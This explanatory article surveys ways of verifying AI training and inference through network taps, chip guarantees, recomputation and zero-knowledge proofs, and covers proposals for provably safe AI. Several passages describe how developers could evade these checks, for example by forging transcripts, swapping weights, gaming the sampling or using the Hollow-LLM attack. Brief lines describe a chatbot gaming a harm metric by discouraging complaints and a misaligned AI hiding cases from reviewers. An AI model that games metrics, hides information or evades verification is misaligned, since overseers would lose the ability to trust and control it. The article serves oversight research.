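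Training is harder to cover than inference. A few hundred chips can serve customers as a self-contained unit, so a data centre with 100,000 chips might have 250 units of 400 chips, and the verifier could tap the modest connection to each one. A large training run joins many such units with very fast links. The verifier would have to either treat the whole cluster as one unit, which reveals less about what happens inside, or tap the fast links, which is more expensive and which engineers are still studying.

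Ambiguous results could cause as much trouble as undetected violations. A mismatch might come from cheating, a software bug or a stray particle that flipped a bit. If the verifier accepts every excuse, a cheater can blame the equipment, but treating every fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on steps that reveal more and more information until they find the cause, but leaves the details open.

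He also presents the whole system as a draft for others to correct, and important parts of it don't exist yet. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of the gateway device in a few months, but this demonstration wouldn't test the checking facility, which has the harder security problem.

### Could rivals trust the same chip?

Cankaya thinks researchers should largely stop trying to make general-purpose processors or AI chips that two rival states can both trust. Experiments have shown that someone in a chip factory can sabotage a circuit without adding any parts or changing its layout, and this kind of sabotage is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. He also points out that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would accept, and have succeeded only with extremely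 simple chips.

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) partly support him in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*. They reviewed ways to protect a chip from design through manufacture and found that no single technique was enough, but they concluded that verifiers should combine several.

Supporters of flexHEGs favour a similar combination. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) accepts that states probably wouldn't rely on improvised early versions for long. It proposes that an international body choose a standard design and build trust in it, while national intelligence agencies look for attempts to evade the system, much as they do with nuclear weapons. Some people would still obtain small amounts of unmonitored compute, but probably not enough to build the most powerful models.

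Petrie and Aarne ask rivals to trust only the guarantee processor, which is much smaller than the AI chip, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. But they would like that processor to re-check the work of one of the 192 computing units on an advanced NVIDIA chip, handle encryption and accept updates. These tasks would make it far more complicated than the chips that arms control researchers managed to agree on, so those researchers' experience is fairly strong evidence against quick success.

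Random inspections would be a good deterrent to sabotage that experts can recognise, because a government that put a hidden function into a million devices would have to worry that a rival might take any one of them apart. No number of inspections would help against a change that experts can't detect.

The network design doesn't eliminate the need for trusted chips either. Cankaya proposes that each side distrust any processor it didn't make and assemble at home. The United States and China could probably make the simple security-critical parts, but a country without a chip industry would have to depend on another country's. For most countries, a well-examined common design might be the better option.

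Taps can show that a developer broke a rule, while a flexHEG could stop the chip from breaking it. Taps are therefore not a full substitute if governments want a guarantee about future behaviour. But if a chip can enforce rules, foreign governments might use it to shut down a country's AI industry, which gives that country another reason to reject it. Requiring several signatures reduces this risk but does not remove it. Rules imposed by one country could make the problem worse. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that measures such as the Chip Security Act could erode foreign trust in American technology if they are badly designed.

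Experts remain deeply divided over whether hardware checks could work between rival states. Estimates presented to the UN Scientific Advisory Board ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab, two of whose members co-wrote the survey of chip manufacturing, is among those still pursuing such hardware. The lab expected to release its first design profile in late 2026, which would give both sides a more specific proposal to debate.

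## Checking a declared computation by re-running it or proving it

Network taps and attestation can produce a record that a developer can't easily alter, but a verifier still has to test whether the developer's account of that record is true. Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model on a certain dataset, for a certain number of steps, from random starting weights. The verifier can repeat part of the work and compare the results, which is called recomputation, or ask for a mathematical proof that the computation happened as declared.

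Re-running a declared computation takes fairly little computing power, but a machine other than the developer's has to handle the developer's secrets. A proof can keep those secrets hidden and needs no such machine, but producing one takes far more computing power than the original computation.

### Snapshots and training records

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an early design for checking training runs. Software built into each AI chip would save a snapshot of the chip's share of the model's weights at random moments, perhaps once every ten days, and store a commitment to it. The developer would keep a transcript of every run, containing the settings, the training data in order of use, and checkpoints (copies of the full weights saved at intervals). Inspectors would visit randomly chosen chips, read the stored commitments, and ask for the transcript of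 the run that produced each snapshot.

A snapshot is good evidence because training with the same starting weights, data and settings gives nearly the same result, and there is almost no chance of reaching the same millions of weights any other way. A developer that had trained a forbidden model would have to invent a false training history that ends at exactly the weights on the chip.

Large runs are easiest to find because they use more chips or use them for longer. Shavit calculated that, for a developer with 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, about 770 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, a 2020 language model that used about a thirtieth as much compute, would require about 24,000 inspections.

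A developer might claim that a snapshot of trained weights was only the random starting point. Shavit would require starting weights to come from a known random number generator with a declared seed, which would also stop a developer from presenting one long run as several short ones. To make it harder to write a false transcript afterwards, the developer would commit to its data and settings before training, when it couldn't know which weights the chip would save. It isn't obvious how to do this for reinforcement learning, which developers rely on much more than they did in 2023, because the model produces much of the data during training. Shavit left open whether any check could provably rule out false transcripts, and other researchers had already found ways to fool the method he was building on.

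### Re-running part of the work

Repeating a whole training run would take as much compute as the original. Shavit's verifier instead picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, it trains from the earlier checkpoint on the recorded data and compares the result with the later one. It does this on a small computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, much like the checking facility in Cankaya's later design.

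A re-run may not exactly match the declared result even if the developer is honest. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions matters. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums into many parts and may combine them in a different order each time. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that results also change with the low-level software and with how many requests the chip handles together. If a tiny difference changes one word of a chatbot's answer, every later word may change too.

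The verifier therefore has to accept any result that is close enough. The check passes when ‖*W* − *W′*‖ < *ε*, where *ε* is the largest distance allowed between the recorded checkpoint's weights *W* and the recomputed weights *W′*. Honest developers fail if this tolerance is too small, but a dishonest developer can make small deliberate changes and blame rounding if it is too large. The right value also depends on how many steps lie between the checkpoints, because the differences build up.

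Developers can avoid most of this by making their chips add in a fixed order. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, reported a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. This is harder for larger models, because engineers often split a single multiplication across several chips. Existing fixed-order settings then reduce the communication speed between those chips by 64% to 89%, so someone would have to write new software.

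Recomputation already works at a modest scale. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model, or train it further on their data. AFTUNE divides the work into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers of the model over a few training steps. The company stores the numbers at the edges of each block and sends the customer commitments to those numbers. The customer later picks some blocks, and a sealed part of a processor re-runs them and reports whether the results match within a tolerance. The customer never sees the weights but has to trust the sealed hardware, so the check has all the weaknesses of attestation.

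*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that AFTUNE slowed training by 11% to 36% and stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples with a 14-billion-parameter model. A company could tolerate this when fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. At the same rate, 100 million examples would need roughly 9 to 15 million gigabytes of storage.

### How much a random sample can catch

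Both designs check only a sample, so the formula for random comprehension audits also applies here. If a fraction *f* of the steps is altered and *k* steps are checked, the chance of catching at least one altered step is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

| Share of steps altered | Chance of a catch with 300 checks | Chance of a catch with 3,000 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Over 99.99% | 299 |
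| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | About 3 million |

A few hundred checks are therefore more than enough to catch a developer that lies on a large scale. If a developer declared one dataset and trained on another, nearly every declared step would be false, and even a handful of checks would probably expose the lie.

Random checks are again very unlikely to catch a single altered step, and here one may be all a developer needs. The developer could swap in the weights of an undeclared model between two checkpoints and train honestly from there, and every other segment would pass. The verifier could look for such a swap by measuring how far the weights moved between checkpoints and re-running the segments where they moved most. To evade this check, the developer would have to spread the change over many segments, which would make random checks more likely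 to catch it.

The formula also assumes that the developer can't predict or influence which steps are chosen. The developer therefore has to commit to all its records before anyone draws the sample.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for a machine that both sides trust. The developer produces a file that shows it did the computation as declared and reveals nothing else. Xia and colleagues describe three building blocks that recur in such proofs for neural networks: commitments, a procedure called sumcheck, and lookups.

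The developer first commits to the model's weights and the intermediate results of the computation. Later it can "open" a commitment, which here means proving a particular fact about the hidden numbers.

Sumcheck deals with long sums. Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying matrices, and every entry in the product of two matrices is a sum. Suppose the left matrix has rows (2, 3) and (1, 4), and the right matrix has columns (4, 5) and (1, 2). The product has rows (23, 8) and (24, 9), and its top-left entry is 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23. The developer could prove that entry as follows:

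1. Each side treats the hidden row and column as straight lines. The row (2, 3) becomes *a*(*x*) = 2 + *x*, which equals 2 when *x* is 0 and 3 when *x* is 1. The column (4, 5) becomes *b*(*x*) = 4 + *x*. Only the developer knows these formulas.
2. The developer multiplies the two lines and sends the result, *p*(*x*) = 8 + 6*x* + *x*².
3. The verifier checks that *p*(0) + *p*(1) = 8 + 15 = 23.
4. The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and calculates *p*(10) = 168.
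5. The developer opens its commitments at 10, which proves that the hidden lines have the values 12 and 14 there. Since 12 × 14 = 168, the verifier accepts.

If the developer falsely claimed that the entry was 24, it would have to send a different formula, such as 9 + 5*x* + *x*², to pass step 3. At *x* = 10, this formula gives 159, but the committed lines still give 168. Two different formulas of this kind can agree at no more than two values of *x*. If the verifier picks from about two billion numbers, a false claim has at most about a one-in-a-billion chance of passing.

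This toy version leaks information, because anyone could factor the formula in step 2 and guess the row and column. Real zero-knowledge systems add random masks to prevent this. They also check a random combination of all the entries instead of checking them one at a time. For longer sums, each round of questions halves the number of terms left, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. The verifier does little work, but the developer has to work through every term.

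Lookups handle steps that aren't sums, such as the functions that determine how strongly each artificial neuron responds. The two sides agree in advance on a table of allowed inputs and outputs. For a function that turns negative numbers into zero, the table would include (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The developer proves that every pair it used is in the table. If the developer claimed that −1 had become 1, the proof would fail because the table doesn't contain (−1, 1).

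### What proofs cost

AI chips are fast because they do low-precision arithmetic, but proofs need exact arithmetic, which in many systems uses numbers about 256 bits long. Proofs must also account for every intermediate result. Proving one light fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model used about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The work fit on a single chip only because the software handled one layer at a time.

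The table gives overheads as of November 2026. "Light" fine-tuning trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. "Prefill" is the stage when a model reads a prompt, before it starts to answer. The figures for zkLLM and VeriLoRA come from Xia and colleagues' survey. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) gives the relative overhead of FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. Solberg describes FlashProve's settings and his own system, Sable.

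| System | What it proves | Model and chip | Reported speed | Compared with the work itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters; one A100 | 803 seconds, often given as about 15 minutes | Not reported |
| VeriLoRA | One light fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion parameters; one A100 | 122 to 249 seconds (two to four minutes) | About 1,000 times the step |
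| FlashProve | Inference on 1,024-token windows, in batches of 24 | 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion; one H100 | About 111 tokens per second | About 71 to 93 times prefill time |
| Sable | Inference on 4,096 tokens | 32 billion parameters; one RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds | 41 to 50 times computing the same tokens |

These figures are not directly comparable because the systems use different chips, number formats, input lengths and levels of security, and the last column compares them with different kinds of work. FlashProve hides the model's weights, but Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights of a closed model, so Sable suits open models or auditors whom the developer trusts with some information.

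Published figures can also be optimistic. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model, proving a step took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as the step itself, depending on input length. The version of zkLLM they modified still accepted proofs after someone had changed the model's weights. The fault was in the code, not the mathematics, but a verifier relies on both.

Checking a proof is much easier than making one. Sable's verifier takes about 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor to check the 4,096-token proof, and some other systems take only a fraction of a second.

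At a thousandfold overhead, proving a one-month training run on the same chips would take 1,000 months, or about 83 years. Developers could finish sooner by proving many steps in parallel on extra chips, but they would still have to pay for the computing. If the run cost $100 million, proving it would cost about $100 billion. For full proofs of training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues' much higher overhead estimate of about 500,000 times.

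Light fine-tuning is the exception. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step. At the faster rate, 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours. The paper also describes a way to combine the proofs of all the steps into one certificate of about four megabytes, which a laptop can check in a fifth of a second. A company that fine-tunes a model for a hospital or a bank might well find this worthwhile.

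### Proving samples or single properties

Most researchers who want proofs for large training runs have given up on proving every step. Suppose a run has a million steps and each proof takes as much compute as 1,000 steps. Proving 300 random steps would add 30% to the run's compute, while re-running the same 300 would add 0.03%. Re-running is the better choice where both sides can agree on a trusted machine.

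Where they can't, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only parts of sampled steps. Before training, the developer would commit to its dataset, its starting weights and a description of the model, and during training it would commit to intermediate results. Network taps would record the traffic between servers so that the developer couldn't invent a run. An auditor would then choose a step and some random entries from its matrices. The developer would re-run the step on its own chips and prove that the chosen entries were correct and matched the commitments. If the auditor checks 4,605 entries, the chance of missing a change to 1% of all the entries in the matrices is about 1 in 10²⁰.

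The proposal's estimates are a training overhead of about 2% to 10%, mostly from fixed-order arithmetic, and about 36 months to a deployable proof of concept. Nobody has measured these figures on a complete system. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or the use of only part of a network for each token, and the most advanced models increasingly rely on both. The riskiest milestone is to prove the backward pass, the part of a training step that calculates how to adjust the weights. The target for that milestone is a network of at least a million parameters, and leading models have hundreds of thousands of times as many.

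*zkLLMPoT* (2026) verifies a finished model's test results instead of its training. The developer commits to a model, an auditor chooses test inputs, and the developer proves that the model reaches a claimed result on them. The work required for the proof doesn't depend on how long training took. According to Xia and colleagues, proving the main operations for one 512-token input to a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds. Such a proof would let an auditor confirm a test score without receiving the model, but it wouldn't show which data or how much compute the developer used for training.

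Some checks need even less computation and suit a customer who only wants to know whether a provider has secretly substituted another model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to the value of every artificial neuron. Checking neurons at random worked poorly, because differences between two models appeared mostly in the later layers. The verifier therefore starts from one output neuron, checks its value against all the neurons that feed into it, picks one of those at random, and repeats the process back to the input.

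This takes the provider milliseconds instead of minutes. In experiments with image classifiers and a 7-billion-parameter language model, the test always caught models that behaved very differently from the declared one. But it might miss a close substitute, and it reveals some of the model's weights. Anchuri and colleagues tried several natural ways to forge the neuron values and none worked, though others might.

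### Proofs about a simplified copy

All four systems in the cost table prove statements about whole numbers, but developers usually run their models in floating-point arithmetic, which stores fractions approximately. The researchers therefore convert the model into an integer copy, and the proof covers the copy rather than the original. In Sable, the copy and the original had different most likely next tokens at 13.7% of positions in a standard text. The copy scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 83.2% for the original.

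Solberg would have the company serve the integer model to its customers, so that the proof covers exactly what they receive. This solves the problem if the company will accept slightly worse results, but it doesn't help an auditor check a model that the company has already run in floating point. If the company serves the floating-point original and proves the integer copy, it will sometimes be unable to prove an answer that it honestly gave. Song adds that these failures would leak information, because they depend on the model's hidden calculations.

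Song's FlashProve-Next is meant to avoid the copy. The provider runs its model as usual and saves the intermediate results, then commits to them and proves a random sample of small blocks of the computation. Each proof starts from the inputs the chip actually used and shows that the output is within the rounding error expected from that one block. Rounding errors therefore can't build up from block to block, as they do when a verifier re-runs a long stretch of training. In calibration tests on five models, none of more than 1.8 million honest blocks failed.

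The tolerance for false work is much looser. If a fraction *σ* of the computation is false, checking *k* samples detects it with probability 1 − (1 − *σ*)^*k*. By default, the system guarantees detection only when *σ* is at least one half, so a provider could falsify just under half of the work behind every response and still pass. Song argues that the usual ways of saving money, such as switching to a cheaper model, falsify nearly all of the work. This seems right for simple forms of cheating, but a provider that knew the threshold could stay below it.

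FlashProve-Next takes 315 samples at this setting, although seven would be enough to catch, 99% of the time, a computation that is half false. No outsider draws the sample. A fixed rule derives it from the provider's own commitments, so a dishonest provider could change a trivial detail and try again until the sample missed the false parts. The extra samples are meant to guard against 2⁶⁴ such attempts. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would take 2,073 samples, and proofs would need about 6.6 times the resources.

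So far, Song has produced full proofs only for small models. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a version that takes its random choice from outside needed about 570 seconds to prove an answer that the model had produced in 5.5 seconds, roughly 103 times as long. Song therefore suggests that providers commit to every response but prove only about 1% of them, chosen at random. Proving that 1% would still roughly double the computing needed to serve customers.

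A proof can also mislead even when it is valid and exact. Xia and colleagues describe the "Hollow-LLM" attack, in which a provider chooses weights so that most of a large model does nothing useful. The model has the advertised design and number of parameters, and the proof correctly shows that the answers came from the committed weights, but the provider has done only the work of a much smaller model. An auditor could guard against this by first testing the model's abilities, then accepting only proofs tied to the same commitment as the model that passed.

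## The case for AI systems designed so that safety can be proved

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a developer did a computation as declared, but not that the resulting system is safe. Some researchers want developers to prove safety as well, by designing AI systems around a guarantee that anyone can check. An inspector would then only have to check the proof, which a small program can do, and confirm that the approved design is the one in use, which hardware attestation might help with.

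Supporters of this approach think testing can never give enough confidence. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports theory more than proof, since bridge engineers rely on estimates and generous safety margins.

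### The three parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues call their approach "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

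Without a world model, people can prove things only about a system's inputs and outputs, for example that a program never prints a certain word. They can't prove that a printed sentence won't hurt someone, because that depends on the world outside the program.

Each part can be weak or strong. These are some of the levels that Dalrymple and colleagues describe:

| Part | Weak | Strong | Stronger still |
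|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | A model of causes and probabilities that human experts have fully audited | A model proved to be consistent with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties | A formal statement of everything people might want in every situation |
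| Verifier | A standard set of tests | A reliable upper limit on the probability of failure | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The AI itself can remain a black box. If the verifier checks each output before it takes effect, nobody needs to know how the AI arrived at it.

### A robot inside a proven envelope

Suppose a neural network controls the speed of a robot on a straight warehouse track. The specification is that the robot must never run into a stationary obstacle. The designers can't prove much about the network, so they put a simple guard between it and the motor. Ten times a second, the network outputs a command, and the guard either passes it on or applies the brakes.

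The world model consists mainly of three numbers. The brakes slow the robot by at least 2 metres per second every second, the motor speeds it up by at most 1 metre per second every second, and the distance sensor is wrong by at most 0.1 metres.

The robot is inside its safe envelope if it has room to stop, meaning *d* ≥ *v*²/(2 × 2), where *d* is the distance to the obstacle in metres and *v* is the speed in metres per second. The guard passes on a command only if the robot would still be inside the envelope after the worst tenth of a second that the model allows. At 4 metres per second, the robot could travel about 0.4 metres in that time and reach 4.1 metres per second, and it would then need 4.2 metres to stop. With the allowance for sensor error, the guard requires a reading of about 4.71 metres. If the sensor reads 5 metres, the network stays in control, but if it reads 4.5, the guard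 brakes and the robot stops with at least 0.4 metres to spare.

The proof takes four steps:

1. The robot starts at rest, so it is inside the envelope.
2. If the guard passes on a command, the robot is still inside the envelope at the next decision, because the guard allowed for the worst case.
3. If the guard brakes, the robot also stays inside, because every metre it travels shortens its stopping distance by at least a metre.
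4. The robot is therefore always inside the envelope, and a robot that always has room to stop never hits the obstacle.

This holds for any neural network, even one trained to crash the robot. The developer could replace the network every week without needing a new proof.

The proof depends on everything in the world model, and on the brakes acting immediately, the sensor detecting the obstacle, and the guard's hardware working. Suppose spilled oil cuts the braking to 1.5 metres per second every second. A robot travelling at 4.1 metres per second at the edge of its envelope would then hit the obstacle at about 2 metres per second, and the proof would still be mathematically correct. The specification also doesn't require the robot to be useful, so a robot that never moves would satisfy it.

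Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, the guarantee holds for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. The robot makes 288,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift, so if *ε* is one in a million, the guarantee is only about 75% certain to hold for the whole shift. Raising that to 99.9% would require an *ε* of about one in 290 million, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure an error rate that small.

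They therefore recommend monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong, and having a trustworthy backup take over if it is. The robot could measure its braking every time it stops, for example, and slow down if the brakes had weakened. The backup matters because some systems can't just switch off, such as a self-driving car, which has to get out of traffic first.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also favour guards. They consider it infeasible to understand AI components well enough to show that they won't fail, and they call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative". But they add that many guards need AI themselves. A car's guard has to recognise other vehicles, so any proof that the guard works would depend on a neural network that nobody has proved correct. Designers can reduce this problem by using several different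 detectors. If two detectors each miss one obstacle in 1,000, both will miss only one in a million, provided their failures are independent, which they might not be if fog can blind both at once.

### Programs that carry their own proofs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) goes further, proposing that computers be prevented from running unproved software. The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from computer scientist George Necula's 1998 thesis. Software comes with a proof that it will satisfy a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the software. Finding such a proof can be extremely hard, but checking it is easy, so the proof could come from an AI that nobody trusts.

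Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this from software to physical machines. Suppose terrorists want an AI to help them design and release a virus. The design software would not produce anything without a proof that it was safe for people. If they tried to use other software, the chips in the data centre would not run it. DNA synthesisers and drones would require proofs too. The hardware would also enforce a fixed procedure, such as a vote, for changing the rules.

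They compare this with drug approval, in which a company has to show that its product is safe before selling it, except that hardware would enforce the decision automatically. They would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to AI chips and the factories that make them.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems deployed under this scheme generally won't be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful knowledge and algorithms, and AI tools would then turn these into ordinary code with proofs. They acknowledge that this is controversial. Three years later, the leading AI models are still neural networks, so a rule that chips may run only proved code would currently exclude all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues' version fits existing AI more easily, because a guard can be placed around a neural network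 without replacing it.

### What people have proved about neural networks

Many proofs about neural networks concern local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the answer. For example, suppose a very small network calculates 2*x* − *y* from two sensor readings and brakes if the result is above 1. The readings are *x* = 1 and *y* = 0.5, but each could be wrong by up to 0.1. Then 2*x* is between 1.8 and 2.2, and *y* is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the result is between 1.2 and 1.8. This arithmetic proves that the network will brake for all of the infinitely many possible true readings within that margin of error.

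This method ignores connections between values. For example, *x* − *x* is always zero, but if *x* is between 0.9 and 1.1 and the method treats the two copies as unrelated, it gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up as networks get deeper and can make the range too wide to be useful. More precise methods need much more computing.

Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an anonymous overview, puts the limit of formal verification at about a million neurons in specialised cases. It covers local robustness and Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. The exact figure deserves little weight, and besides size, another obstacle is stating the safety property mathematically. People can write "this picture still counts as a pedestrian if every pixel changes slightly" as a range of numbers, but nobody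 knows how to do that for "this answer gives no useful help with a biological weapon".

In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme that she directs, Ammann (2026) favours a different method for networks that control physical equipment. A second neural network is trained to find a certificate, a compact mathematical object whose existence implies that the system has the desired property. Finding a certificate may take a lot of computing, but checking it takes much less. In the robot example, the certificate is the quantity *d* − *v*²/4. The robot is safe as long as this quantity never falls below zero, so nobody has to simulate every journey. An engineer can write that certificate by hand, but a power grid would probably need a learned one.

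### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The funding agency ARIA has backed Safeguarded AI with £59 million, and the programme runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

The programme has since changed course twice. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a strand that would have developed specialised AI for the task. David Dalrymple, who then led the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for fine-tuning went to the tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications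 and made cybersecurity the main focus.

Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely". ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that rapid progress disproved the hypothesis that developers might not release high-risk AI openly. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient, for example by having AI write secure software with proofs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

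There is good evidence that such software works. In HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by testers, including attacks on a crewed helicopter. But while a verified firewall protects people from some of the things an AI might do, it doesn't show that the AI is safe. The current programme could therefore succeed without settling the original question.

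Some of its theoretical work is closer to that question. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active projects at Oxford on certifying AI agents and at Birmingham on certificates for how systems behave over time. A project on verifying neural networks has closed.

### Cheap proof moves the work elsewhere

Until recently, the effort of writing proofs was one of the strongest reasons to doubt this approach. That effort usually grew quickly with the size of the system, and Tegmark and Omohundro describe the work on seL4 as "gargantuan". Writing in 2023, they were encouraged that an AI system had proved 82.6% of the theorems in an existing library.

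Progress since then has been rapid. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The company published the proof in September 2026. In October, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of agents had formalised the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long, and the work also exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

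These agents had a precise statement to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem states that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. That fits on one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means. There is no such statement of what it means for a chatbot to be safe, and one would also have to describe the chatbot's users.

Suppose writing the proofs accounts for 80% of the cost of a verified system, and the specification and world model account for the other 20%. If AI makes the proofs a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls to about 21% of what it was, and nearly all of the remainder goes to the specification and the model. Ammann similarly concludes that as AI does more of the proving, confidence in the result depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully.

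Mistakes in a specification may also become more dangerous as AI improves. Dalrymple and colleagues warn about Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A company might specify, for example, that its chatbot must keep the number of users reporting harm below a certain level. The chatbot could meet this requirement by discouraging people from complaining.

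AI can also help with specifications by suggesting new ones, criticising them and finding cases where two drafts conflict. One draft for the warehouse robot might forbid it to come within a metre of a person, while another might only forbid it to touch one. An AI could point out that the drafts differ when someone walks up to a parked robot, and people could then decide which they meant. This seems very useful for finding ambiguities, but it can't tell people what to value, and a misaligned AI might hide the cases that matter most. Ammann acknowledges that the benefit depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is.

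Specifying a whole system instead of its parts can also help, an approach Dalrymple and colleagues take from work by Sanjit Seshia and others. It may be impossible to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but "keep a safe distance from everything on the road" is much easier to formalise. This approach still requires a model of the road and everyone on it.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

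Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the most detailed criticism. Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that no engineered system in use today has a formal guarantee about what it will do in the physical world. The software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars was guaranteed free of certain internal bugs, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

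Martinez Suñe replies that guaranteed safe AI doesn't promise a failure rate of zero. The specification can allow a small probability of harm, and the proof shows that the system stays within that limit. This correction is fair and makes the goal more realistic, but the calculated probability is only as accurate as the world model, so the reply doesn't answer the objection that the model may be wrong.

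Biology is a particularly hard case. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI that would verify whether the risk from any DNA sequence was below a set limit. Dickson thinks this would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need detailed data about the body's initial state. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

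A reply posted with Dickson's article objects that the proposals include much narrower checks, such as a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues propose both narrow and broader checks, so each side is partly right. A machine that won't make anything on a list of known pathogens looks achievable and would be valuable, but it would offer no guarantee against a new pathogen, which is one of the main things people fear from advanced AI.

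People are harder still to model. Dalrymple and colleagues would have the verifier check every behaviour in a broad set, rather than try to predict exactly what a person will do. For a warehouse robot, the model could let people walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The robot would then need more room, but the safety guarantee could still hold. But the set can't be too broad. If the model let other drivers do anything physically possible, no car on a public road could be proved safe, because someone could always swerve into it.

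For a chatbot, the set would have to include everything a reader might believe or do after reading an answer. A commenter on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could produce such a model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. This is probably the biggest gap in the proposal. A broad enough model would rule out almost any conversation, but a narrower one might omit the kind of manipulation people worry about.

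Dalrymple and colleagues also reply more generally that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that no inspector could read. They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps auditors, who can challenge a stated assumption about braking distance much more easily than one hidden in a set of tests.

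Monitoring a system while it runs is useful even when people have a guarantee, although another commenter on Ammann's post argued that a real guarantee would make it pointless. The robot's guarantee depends on its brakes, and monitoring can reveal that they have become weaker.

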